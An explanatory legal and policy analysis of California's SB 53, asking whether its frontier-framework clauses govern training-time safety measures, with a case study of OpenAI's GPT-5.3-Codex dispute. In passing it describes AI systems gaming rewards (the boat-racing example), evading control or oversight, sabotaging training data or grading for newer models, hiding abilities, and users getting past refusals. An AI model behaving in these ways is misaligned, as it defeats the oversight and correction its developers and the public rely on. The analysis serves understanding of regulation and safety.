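# What California's SB 53 requires AI developers to say about mitigations, and whether it reaches training

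## The law, the companies it covers, and two kinds of mitigation

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its Senate bill number, addresses the gravest dangers of the most powerful AI models. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first U.S. state law aimed specifically at such models. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with a similar structure, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

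The Act's central requirement is that each of the largest developers write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out, under ten headings, the developer's protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Act also covers reports on newly released models, reports of dangerous incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

### Who must publish a framework

A company must publish a framework if it meets two tests. First, it must develop a frontier model, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to do that many. The count includes the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to the model's weights. Second, the developer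 and its affiliates must together have had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company that meets only the first test must still publish basic facts about each model it releases, but it does not have to publish a framework.

A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, whether or not it ever releases the resulting model. The Act can therefore apply to a company while a model is still in training, but this does not by itself mean that the Act regulates how the company trains it.

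Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put only a few models above the computing threshold in October 2025, including models from OpenAI and xAI. They expected the other major laboratories to cross it soon. Brookings estimated that the law covers five to eight companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also put the threshold far above any existing model, which the analysts' count contradicts. By late 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google had all published frameworks. A fixed threshold will cover more models as training runs grow, a problem that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, raises for every rule of this type.

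Both tests have critics. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models fell below the computing threshold in 2025, although US government testers had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Business groups objected to the revenue test on similar grounds, and the Governor's own expert group had cautioned against generic tests based on a developer's size. The legislature kept the revenue test and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

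### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework has to address catastrophic risk and nothing wider, so this definition limits everything a developer must write about mitigation. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will play a material part in one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

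- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a model that slightly worsens the health of a million users through separate conversations. It also excludes a model that escapes its developer's control but could not plausibly cause harm on the required scale.

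The Act also explicitly excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The exclusion for public information follows from the idea in the expert group's report that policymakers should look at marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people already face from, say, a search engine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis legislators had in September 2025, explains that a search engine might point someone to writing about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could pull that information together and guide the person through making one.

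Because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers "development," a risk that arises while a company is still building a model can qualify, even if no customer ever uses the model.

### How a developer makes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers, usually in stages.

1. In pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. Each error leads to a small correction of the weights. This stage produces most of the model's knowledge, including knowledge that could do harm.
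2. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer assembles examples of good responses and trains the model to imitate them. Some of the examples are refusals.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. The scores may come from people who compare two answers, from another AI system that applies written principles, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs.

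A well-known hazard of the third stage is that a system can learn to earn rewards through behavior its developer didn't intend. The committee's analysis gives an example involving Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game, with points as its reward. The system found that it could score more by circling in a harbor, hitting other boats and catching fire, than by winning the race. A developer's choice of data and rewards therefore affects safety long before anyone decides whether to release the model.

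### A refusal and a filter

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and the chatbot doesn't help. A developer can bring this about in two quite different ways.

One is a training-time measure, which is to train the model to refuse. The developer collects requests of this sort, pairs each with a refusal, fine-tunes the model on the pairs, and then uses reinforcement learning to reward refusing and penalize complying. This changes the weights, so the tendency to refuse becomes a property of the model.

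The other kind of mitigation leaves the model as it is and puts a filter around it. A second program, often a smaller language model, reads the question and the draft answer. If it classifies them as dangerous, it blocks the reply the model would otherwise have given. Filters, account monitoring and limits on who may use a model are all deployment safeguards. Developers often train the filter too, but it is not a training-time measure in the sense used here, because the main model's weights stay the same.

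The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, uses more categories, but the main ones fit this distinction. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data and teaching a model to refuse change the model itself, while classifiers, human review of flagged conversations, identity checks and staged release operate outside it.

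The two measures look much the same to the user, but they fail under different conditions. People can often get past refusal training by rewording a request or breaking it into steps. Anyone able to fine-tune the model can undo the training, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples, as the Forum reports. Too much refusal training makes a model decline ordinary medical questions. A filter adds cost and delay, and a user may get past it by spreading a question over several innocent-looking messages or accounts. The filter runs on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without it.

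When the risk is that a model evades control, a monitor may catch the model getting around its restrictions, but only training affects whether it tends to try. According to the Forum's report, however, the field lacked reliable ways to measure how well such training works, and a model might perform well in training while learning goals other than the intended ones. Being able to test filters and monitors may be a sound reason for a developer to rely on them. In practice, developers layer both kinds of mitigation, and how much to rely on each is a matter of judgment.

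Scalable oversight is the hardest case for a law meant to influence those proportions. It means supervising a model on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback works only as well as the people doing the scoring. If reviewers prefer a long program with a subtle flaw to an honest but less impressive one, training rewards the flaw. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue opposing positions so that a human judge can see the weak points of each. Another is recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate progressively harder work. Both methods assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

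Each judgment requires running additional models and takes people's time, and in 2025 the Forum listed the approach as a promising research direction of uncertain effectiveness. A company under commercial pressure can easily put this work off. A law could encourage this work by requiring it, by crediting it when a regulator judges whether mitigations are adequate, or simply by making companies disclose whether they do it. The law could also have no effect if a company can comply equally well by using a filter.

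### Why California chose disclosure

SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener, went further. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model, including cybersecurity protections and the means to shut the model down completely. It would also have required outside audits and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security and that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened a group of scholars to advise on a replacement. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), recommended an approach of "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning was that rules written too early may lock in measures that do not work, while rules written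 too late leave people exposed. On this reasoning, the state should first make companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 along those lines in July 2025. The Assembly committee called the result "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported for the San Francisco Public Press that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. The committee's list of late changes supports this. The changes, which the committee says were made to address opponents' concerns, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and simplified the disclosure duties.

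People who have studied the law disagree about how much disclosure alone can do. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that without it companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete. If so, a disclosure law could protect costly work such as scalable oversight. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University was less hopeful. She told Bloomberg Law, in *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), that the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". If Ji is right, the Act mostly made existing practices mandatory, and it would protect costly training-time work only where a company had already committed to it.

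Descriptions of SB 53 differ on whether it covers training. The committee expected the law to give some insight into the whole process, "from initial training of a foundation model all the way to post deployment". *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, describes the law as focused on deployment and lists pre-training requirements among the parts of SB 1047 that were dropped. Even those requirements, as the committee summarizes them, concerned protocols, security and shutdown, and did not specify what data or rewards a developer should use. The question is whether any clause of SB 53 governs how developers train models, or whether the Act lets them choose what to say about training.

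## What the statute makes a framework say, clause by clause

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes "how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. The developer must follow its own framework, but the requirement for what the framework contains is loose, because a developer can meet it by describing an approach.

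Singer and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, also read the sentence as leaving standards and methods to the company and then requiring the company to follow what it has written. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) likewise finds no minimum standard for the plan. It adds that New York's law has substantially identical text, so a reading of California's clauses largely applies to New York's.

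The duty does have some minimum content. A developer must address all ten topics. The California Legislature also defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a page saying that a company has no such protocols would not be a framework. The duty is weaker for any single method. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes developers as explaining "whether and how" they mitigate risk, which suggests that "we do not use this method" can be an acceptable answer.

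How much detail a framework needs is unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues, writing a year after the Act passed, still list it among the choices California has to make. The Act gives no agency the power to make rules on this. The Office of Emergency Services can issue regulations only about which federal incident-reporting rules may stand in for California's, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes only to three definitions. The question is therefore left to the Attorney General, who can sue, and the legislature, which can amend the Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of how to grade these documents, adds that it is legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

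### The ten topics

A framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. bringing national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
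5. using outside parties to assess the risks and how well the mitigations work;
6. updating the framework, and judging when a changed model needs a new public report;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running the internal governance that puts all of this into practice;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

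Clauses (2) to (5) and (10) contain most of the requirements on mitigation, but clauses (6) and (7) also relate to training. Further training is the usual way to change a model, so it can trigger a new report under clause (6). Clause (7) protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification", and weights exist from the first step of training. But the developer authorizes training, so clause (7) does not limit it.

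### Thresholds: clause (2)

A developer must explain how it defines its thresholds and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a group that evaluates AI models, includes a precise threshold, which a model reaches when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

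Under clause (2), a company could adopt that threshold, set it at eighty hours, or use some other test, because the clause covers whatever thresholds are "used by the large frontier developer". It permits several tiers but does not require them. It also does not specify when the assessment must happen or tie it to any decision, so a company can test during training, after training, or both.

Clause (2) concerns "capabilities", meaning what a model can do, while safety training mostly changes what a model tends to do. METR drew its template mainly from the European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The template also has developers examine a model's propensities, such as deception or resistance to having its goals changed. A California developer could fully comply with clause (2) by measuring only capabilities, and never find out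 whether its safety training had worked.

In its July 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that outside experts could check a company's reports by testing its model against the company's own threshold. The committee cited OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, in which the company wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. This check works only if the company describes its threshold precisely enough for someone else to apply it, and the enacted clause does not require that precision.

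### Mitigations: clause (3)

Clause (3) covers "applying mitigations" based on the threshold assessments, so a developer has to describe how its test results determine its response. The Act does not define a mitigation, so removing dangerous data, training a model to refuse, filtering its answers and checking customers' identities would all qualify. The clause does not specify how many mitigations a developer needs, which kind it should prefer, or how much the risk has to fall.

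The wording is neutral between training and filters, but it implies that the developer assesses a model first and then applies mitigations because of the results. That order is less neutral, because it suits measures a developer can add once there is a model to test, such as a filter or a round of refusal training started because a model has crossed a threshold.

Measures taken earlier in development fit clause (3) less well. A developer that removes virology papers from its pre-training data does so before the new model exists. It might base the decision on tests of an older model, but the clause does not require this. If a company trains every model to refuse dangerous requests regardless of its assessment results, it could arguably leave this training out of its answer to clause (3).

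The clause also ties mitigations only to assessment results, not to any decision the company makes. METR's template shows how a developer could go further. Under it, a company must have strong protection against theft of the weights before it develops a model that reaches the hacking threshold above, and identity checks on users before it releases one.

### Adequacy: clause (4)

Clause (4) requires the company to describe how it reviews its assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. It is the only one of the ten clauses that names specific decisions.

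The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a company can give outside testers access without reaching the first of the two decisions, the decision to deploy.

The second depends on the word "extensively", which, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out, the Act does not define. A few researchers trying a model for an afternoon would presumably not count as extensive use, and a company having the model write most of its code presumably would, but many cases fall between the two. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months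 before release. A company that judged such use to be less than extensive could postpone the review until release.

The clause doesn't set a measure of "adequacy" either. A company might compare the remaining risk with a fixed limit, with the risk from competitors' models, or with the benefits it expects. The clause also attaches no consequence to the company's conclusion, so a company could find its mitigations inadequate and release the model anyway, unless its own framework ruled that out. SB 1047, by contrast, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. ARI's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the general complaint that "mere transparency is insufficient".

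Clause (4) does not cover a developer's decisions about whether to start a training run, whether to continue after a worrying test partway through, what data to use or what to reward. By contrast, according to European Commission guidance that METR cites, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and the developer must assess and mitigate risk continuously from then on. METR's template therefore starts this work when pre-training starts, and adds lighter tests each time the effective computing power doubles and after each later phase of training.

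A review before release can still influence training indirectly. A company that expects the review has a reason to train a model that will pass. If the review goes badly, the company can train the model further or add a filter, which will often be quicker.

### Third parties: clause (5)

Clause (5) requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. It is the only one of the ten clauses that refers to the effectiveness of mitigations rather than their adequacy. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a law firm's summary by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, describes this as using third parties to "audit" effectiveness, but the Act uses the word "assess". An audit usually implies an independent examiner, access to records and a standard to judge them against, and the clause requires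 none of these.

Clause (5) also leaves open who the outside testers are, who pays them, how long they get, and whether they see the model before or after release. It does not tie their assessment to any decision. An outside tester could examine a training-time measure, for instance by trying to talk a model out of its refusals with the filters switched off. But the company decides whether to give testers that version of the model, and a framework that provided only for tests of the finished product would still address clause (5).

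### Internal use: clause (10)

Clause (10) covers catastrophic risk from a company's own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The clause does not require the use to be extensive, and it is not tied to a particular decision, so it applies for as long as the company uses the model. Under a related duty, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

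Circumventing oversight is more closely tied to training than any other conduct the ten clauses name, because training largely determines whether a model tends to attempt it. A thorough answer would therefore discuss training, but a company can also answer without mentioning it, by describing restricted permissions, activity logs and a second model that monitors the first.

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence that a thorough answer might contain into means, motive and opportunity. For motive, they recommend reporting tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved, past cases of it earning rewards by cheating, and findings from research into its internal workings. All of this is evidence about what training has produced. They acknowledge that their recommendations exceed the legal minimum in several respects, and that California leaves companies significant discretion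 over what to report. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, similarly found little guidance on the specifics and proposed their own list, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the safeguards of the public version. Delaney and colleagues warn that staff could misuse these versions more easily. A framework that relied on refusal training to make a release safe would not address these versions, and clause (10) would require a separate account of the risk.

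### Where training appears in the Act

Section 22757.12 does not contain the word "development" or any form of "train". Training appears in the definitions. A foundation model is one "trained on a broad data set", a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and a weight is a number that training adjusts. The computing power counted for a model includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The word "train" also appears in section 22757.14, which requires the Department of Technology, in its yearly review of the definitions, to consider how easily a company can tell whether the Act will apply to it before it begins to train or deploy a model. These passages all help to determine which companies and models the Act covers.

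The statute leaves some doubt about whether a framework applies throughout a training run. A framework must apply to the developer's frontier models, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this excludes a model planned for 3 × 10^26 operations during the first third of its run. But the definition of a frontier developer includes someone who has only "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which implies that an unfinished model can be one. The doubt matters less for safety training, which usually comes late, when a model of this size has probably passed the threshold.

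A separate California law already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they trained on, according to the bill's official digest. Legislators therefore had a precedent for a disclosure duty about training, but the framework clauses contain nothing comparable.

### Arguments that the framework reaches training anyway

**"Development" in the definition of catastrophic risk.** A framework consists of protocols to mitigate catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a company's "development" of a model will contribute to mass harm. A framework must therefore contain protocols for mitigating the risks of development, which consists largely of training. Courts generally try to give every word of a statute some effect, and "development" would have little if a framework could cover only risks from release onward. A 2025 California Legislature bill analysis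 gives this reading some support by describing the transparency report as covering risk assessments used "during the development of the model".

This argument is partly right. A company whose framework ignored what a model might do during training would struggle to show that it had covered catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. But the definition identifies where a risk comes from, not how the company must reduce it. A developer worried that a model might break out of its training environment can reduce that development risk by cutting the network connection or limiting the model's permissions, without changing any training examples or rewards. The enacted rule on transparency reports also has no equivalent of the phrase in the bill analysis. It covers assessments made under the framework, whenever they took place.

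Safety training has a good claim to be one of the "industry-consensus best practices" in clause (1), since the major developers all train their models to refuse some requests. If so, a framework that never mentioned it would omit the industry's most widespread mitigation. Clause (1) could also bring in more demanding practices from abroad. METR's template cites the clause beside a sentence in which its imaginary company aims to meet or exceed the EU's Code of Practice, and then describes risk work that begins at pre-training. A California developer that wrote the same commitment into its framework would have to keep it.

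Clause (1), however, requires the company only to describe how it approaches incorporating such practices. The Act names no standard and appoints nobody to decide when a consensus exists. A company could explain that it considers industry practice each year and adopts what suits its models. Even a generous reading would cover only what most companies already do, such as ordinary refusal training, and would miss less established methods like scalable oversight.

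**Whether a training run is "internal use" under clause (10).** During reinforcement learning, a model may write and run programs on the company's computers for weeks. The company is using the model, the model can do damage, and no outsider is involved. Delaney and colleagues define internal use broadly enough to include unreleased models in general.

The Act's wording counts against treating a training run as internal use. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, which suggests that developing a model is different from using it. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available for use within the organization, which also fits a working tool better than a half-trained model. If a court did treat a training run as internal use, the company would have to describe how it manages the risk from the run, but it could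 do so by describing the containment around the model and leaving out the rewards.

Clause (10) does reach into training in one area. Companies use existing models to write training data, grade answers and build practice tasks for newer models, which is internal use by any definition. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model doing this work could sabotage the newer models by corrupting the data or the grading. If that could lead to a catastrophe, a framework has to describe how the company manages the risk. The company still chooses the method, but none of the ten clauses comes closer to requiring a statement about how a developer trains its models.

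In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature declared that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". "Due care" is a term from negligence law, and the finding lists development before deployment. In another finding, the legislature warned of catastrophic risks from advanced systems unless companies develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". A judge who wanted to hold a developer to a standard of careful training could cite both findings.

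However, findings explain why a legislature acted and do not create duties. The wording of this one also counts against the argument. It declares an intent to create more transparency, then continues with "but", which presents due care as something safety needs in addition to the transparency the Act provides. No operative section requires due care. Kumayama and colleagues note that the Act creates no new liability for harm, although general laws such as false advertising law may still apply. Someone injured by a carelessly trained model would have to rely on laws outside SB 53, which the Act expressly preserves.

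Section 5 of the bill requires courts to **construe the Act liberally** to achieve its purposes. According to the committee's July analysis, one of those purposes was more transparency about "the training and capabilities of foundation models". If a court is unsure whether a vague description of mitigations is enough, this instruction is a reason to require more detail, which could include detail about training.

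Where the text is ambiguous, a court could use liberal construction to reject an evasive framework, or to make a company explain a training-time measure that its framework mentions only in passing. Requiring a particular training method would be a much larger step, because the statute's purpose is transparency and the clauses don't mention training methods. The sponsors told the committee in July that the bill did not "prescribe specific technical standards", and in its September letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates".

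The committee also came to expect less of the framework over the summer. In July it wrote of a "holistic" framework that would give insight into the process from initial training onward. In its September analysis, it dropped the word "holistic" and the sentence about training and capabilities, and wrote that the framework would give "some insight".

### How the mitigation wording changed in 2025

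The July version, including the amendments the committee set out, differs from the September version in ways that affect what a company has to reveal about training. The September wording of the ten topics became law.

| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Describe each item "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each item |
| Mitigations | The mitigations the developer takes, and how it assesses their effectiveness | Applying mitigations based on the threshold assessments |
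| After a threshold | The actions the developer will take if a model reaches each one | No separate item |
| Outside checking | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No equivalent |
| Internal use | The testing procedures, with a reporting schedule in days | Assessing and managing the risk |
| Following the document | "Write, implement" and publish | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish |

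The change to the mitigation item is the most important. The July version would have required a developer to describe the mitigations it "takes", which means listing them. A company that relied on refusal training to keep a model from helping with a weapon would have had to include that training, describe it in specific detail, and explain how it knew the training worked. The enacted clause requires a company to describe its approach to applying mitigations, which it can do without listing every mitigation it uses.

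Industry had sought this kind of change. In a joint letter to the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thanked the bill's author for amendments that changed "the level of detail required". They argued that detailed disclosures can expose trade secrets and help attackers. This concern deserves some weight, since a company that published exactly how it trains a model to refuse might help people get around the refusals.

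The September version was stricter in several respects. It added the words "comply with", a review of the framework at least once a year, and new topics on outside standards and internal governance. It also added the adequacy review in clause (4), although the July version had already required companies to publish their reasoning for deciding to deploy a model. The legislature tied companies more explicitly to their frameworks but let them give less detail about their mitigations.

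The committee's summary no longer matched the bill's text. Its September analysis still describes the framework as disclosing "the measures used to mitigate catastrophic risks" and how the developer evaluates their effectiveness. That sentence is identical to the one in the July analysis, so it was more likely left over from the earlier draft than based on a careful reading of the new one. A lawyer arguing for fuller disclosure could still cite it as evidence of what legislators believed they were voting for.

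The enacted law omits the independent audits that would have begun in 2030. An auditor would have reported whether a company had followed its protocol and any place where the protocol was too unclear to tell. The enacted law doesn't give anyone the task of reporting unclear passages.

Neither version required developers to use any training method, but the July wording would have revealed more about the methods they had already chosen.

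### Two invented frameworks

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, set the same threshold, which a model crosses by correctly answering more than 100 of 200 expert questions about fixing failed virology experiments. Each company has a new model that answers 120 correctly.

In its framework, Alder commits to training any model that crosses the threshold to refuse dangerous requests. It will fine-tune the model on examples of refusals and then use reinforcement learning to reward refusing, until the model helps with no more than 10 of 1,000 dangerous test requests. Birch's framework lists only filters. Once a model crosses the threshold, Birch will use a second program to screen questions and answers, and will adjust that program until no more than 10 of the same 1,000 requests get through.

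Clause (3) requires a company to describe how it applies mitigations based on its assessments. Alder and Birch both satisfy the clause because each names a mitigation and ties it to the test result. It makes no difference under the clause that Alder changed the model itself and Birch did not. Either company could also have set its limit at 100 requests instead of 10 and still have satisfied the clause.

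The two documents have different consequences if the developers later change their safeguards. Suppose Alder, short of time, skips the reinforcement learning and adds a filter, and the model still stays within the limit of 10 requests in 1,000. Alder has failed to comply with its own framework and may face a penalty. Birch has always trained its models to refuse as well, but never put this in its framework, and it now stops the training to save money. The filter still meets the limit, so Birch has complied. Yet Birch's change could be more dangerous, because anyone who stole the weights would now have a capable model with no tendency to refuse.

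A cautious lawyer at Alder would therefore take the training method out of the next version. Under the July wording, Birch would have had to describe its refusal training for as long as it was one of the company's mitigations, and to publish a revised document if dropping the training was a material change.

As a middle course, Alder's lawyer might write that the company "will apply appropriate safeguards, which may include safety training". That sentence mentions training but commits Alder to nothing. It is unclear whether it satisfies clause (3), because it doesn't explain how a test result leads to any particular safeguard. A court that took the instruction on liberal construction seriously might well reject it, but the likely remedy would be a clearer description, which Alder could supply by describing a filter.

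## OpenAI: a disputed release and a framework that names no training method

### How a description becomes binding

SB 53 lets a large frontier developer choose most of what it promises in its framework, then lets the state penalize it for breaking those promises. The law does this mainly through two rules. The developer must comply with its published framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework.

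The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so honesty does not excuse an unreasonable statement. The exception does not cover the duty to comply with the framework. A company that fails to follow its own framework because it sincerely misread it has still broken the Act.

A large developer that breaks either rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to failing to report a critical safety incident or to publish "a compliant document" where the Act requires one. The Act does not define what counts as a single violation, so it is unclear whether ignoring one clause for six months would count as one violation or many. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though an advocacy group can complain to the Attorney General's office. The penalty section provides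 only for payment of money and does not mention court orders to withdraw a model or train it differently.

The two rules affect training in different ways. Suppose a company writes in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that it trained the model to refuse requests for malware. If it didn't, the statement is false and the company may owe a penalty, even if its framework never mentions training. A company that did train the model this way can still drop the training from its next model, as Birch did in the earlier example, unless its framework promises it. Even then, the Act allows the company to remove the promise from its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

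### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early test of the duty to comply came on February 5, 2026, five weeks after the Act took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own rules required.

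Those rules were in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It can do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of significant software flaws.

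GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged at that level. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. Earlier models had missed at least one. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out High capability.

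For a model at this level, the Preparedness Framework requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse by outsiders. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, and the dispute centers on this requirement. A misaligned model pursues ends its developer did not intend, for instance by hiding its abilities or sabotaging research. The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered the misalignment requirement and that OpenAI had not met it.

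OpenAI nearly admitted that it had not met the standard. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but it wrote in the system card that the monitoring was not in real time. The monitoring therefore could not prevent harm in the way an adequate report on internal safeguards would require. The case depends on whether the requirement applied.

OpenAI answered that misalignment safeguards are required only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction. The phrase comes from the risk description column of the framework's table, where OpenAI wrote that an autonomous model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. The column that lists the safeguards has no such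 condition. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that a High cyber rating alone was enough to require the safeguards.

The layout of the table favors the Midas Project's position. OpenAI wrote the limits on each type of safeguard beside it. Misuse safeguards are for external deployment, and misalignment safeguards are for large-scale internal deployment. A reader would expect any condition about autonomy to appear there too. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous.

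The ambiguity predates the dispute, however. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis published ten months earlier, in April 2025, concluded that a High cyber rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, but found the relevant passages confusing. One source of confusion is a separate table in which OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" to a model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If a High cyber rating were enough to trigger the safeguards, that entry would be redundant for cybersecurity.

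The same analysis notes that OpenAI treats "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one possible way to show that a model is safe from misalignment. This counts against OpenAI, because if a lack of autonomy is something to demonstrate in the case for its safeguards, it is hard to see why it should excuse the company from making that case.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence for this was thin. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability on "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for the ability. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks, and find new results, after tens of hours of work. This persistence is a reason to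 doubt OpenAI's conclusion, though it does not prove that a model could run a cyberattack unaided. OpenAI assumed the worse case when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but the better case when it was unsure about autonomy.

The good-faith exception would help OpenAI only against a charge that it made a false statement. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's findings, points out that OpenAI opened the system card by saying that the High rating activated the associated safeguards. A reader could take this to mean all of them. But OpenAI disclosed its narrower reading later in the same document, so a court might well find the statement reasonable.

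A charge of failing to comply would depend on what the clause means, and the Act gives no rule for interpreting a framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. OpenAI alone wrote its framework, but it is an open question whether the same principle applies to a framework.

### No ruling on the clause

The dispute matters under SB 53 only if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's frontier AI framework in February. Nolan treated the framework's commitments as legally binding at the time. OpenAI's reply, as Nolan reported it, disputed what the clause meant but did not dispute that it was legally binding.

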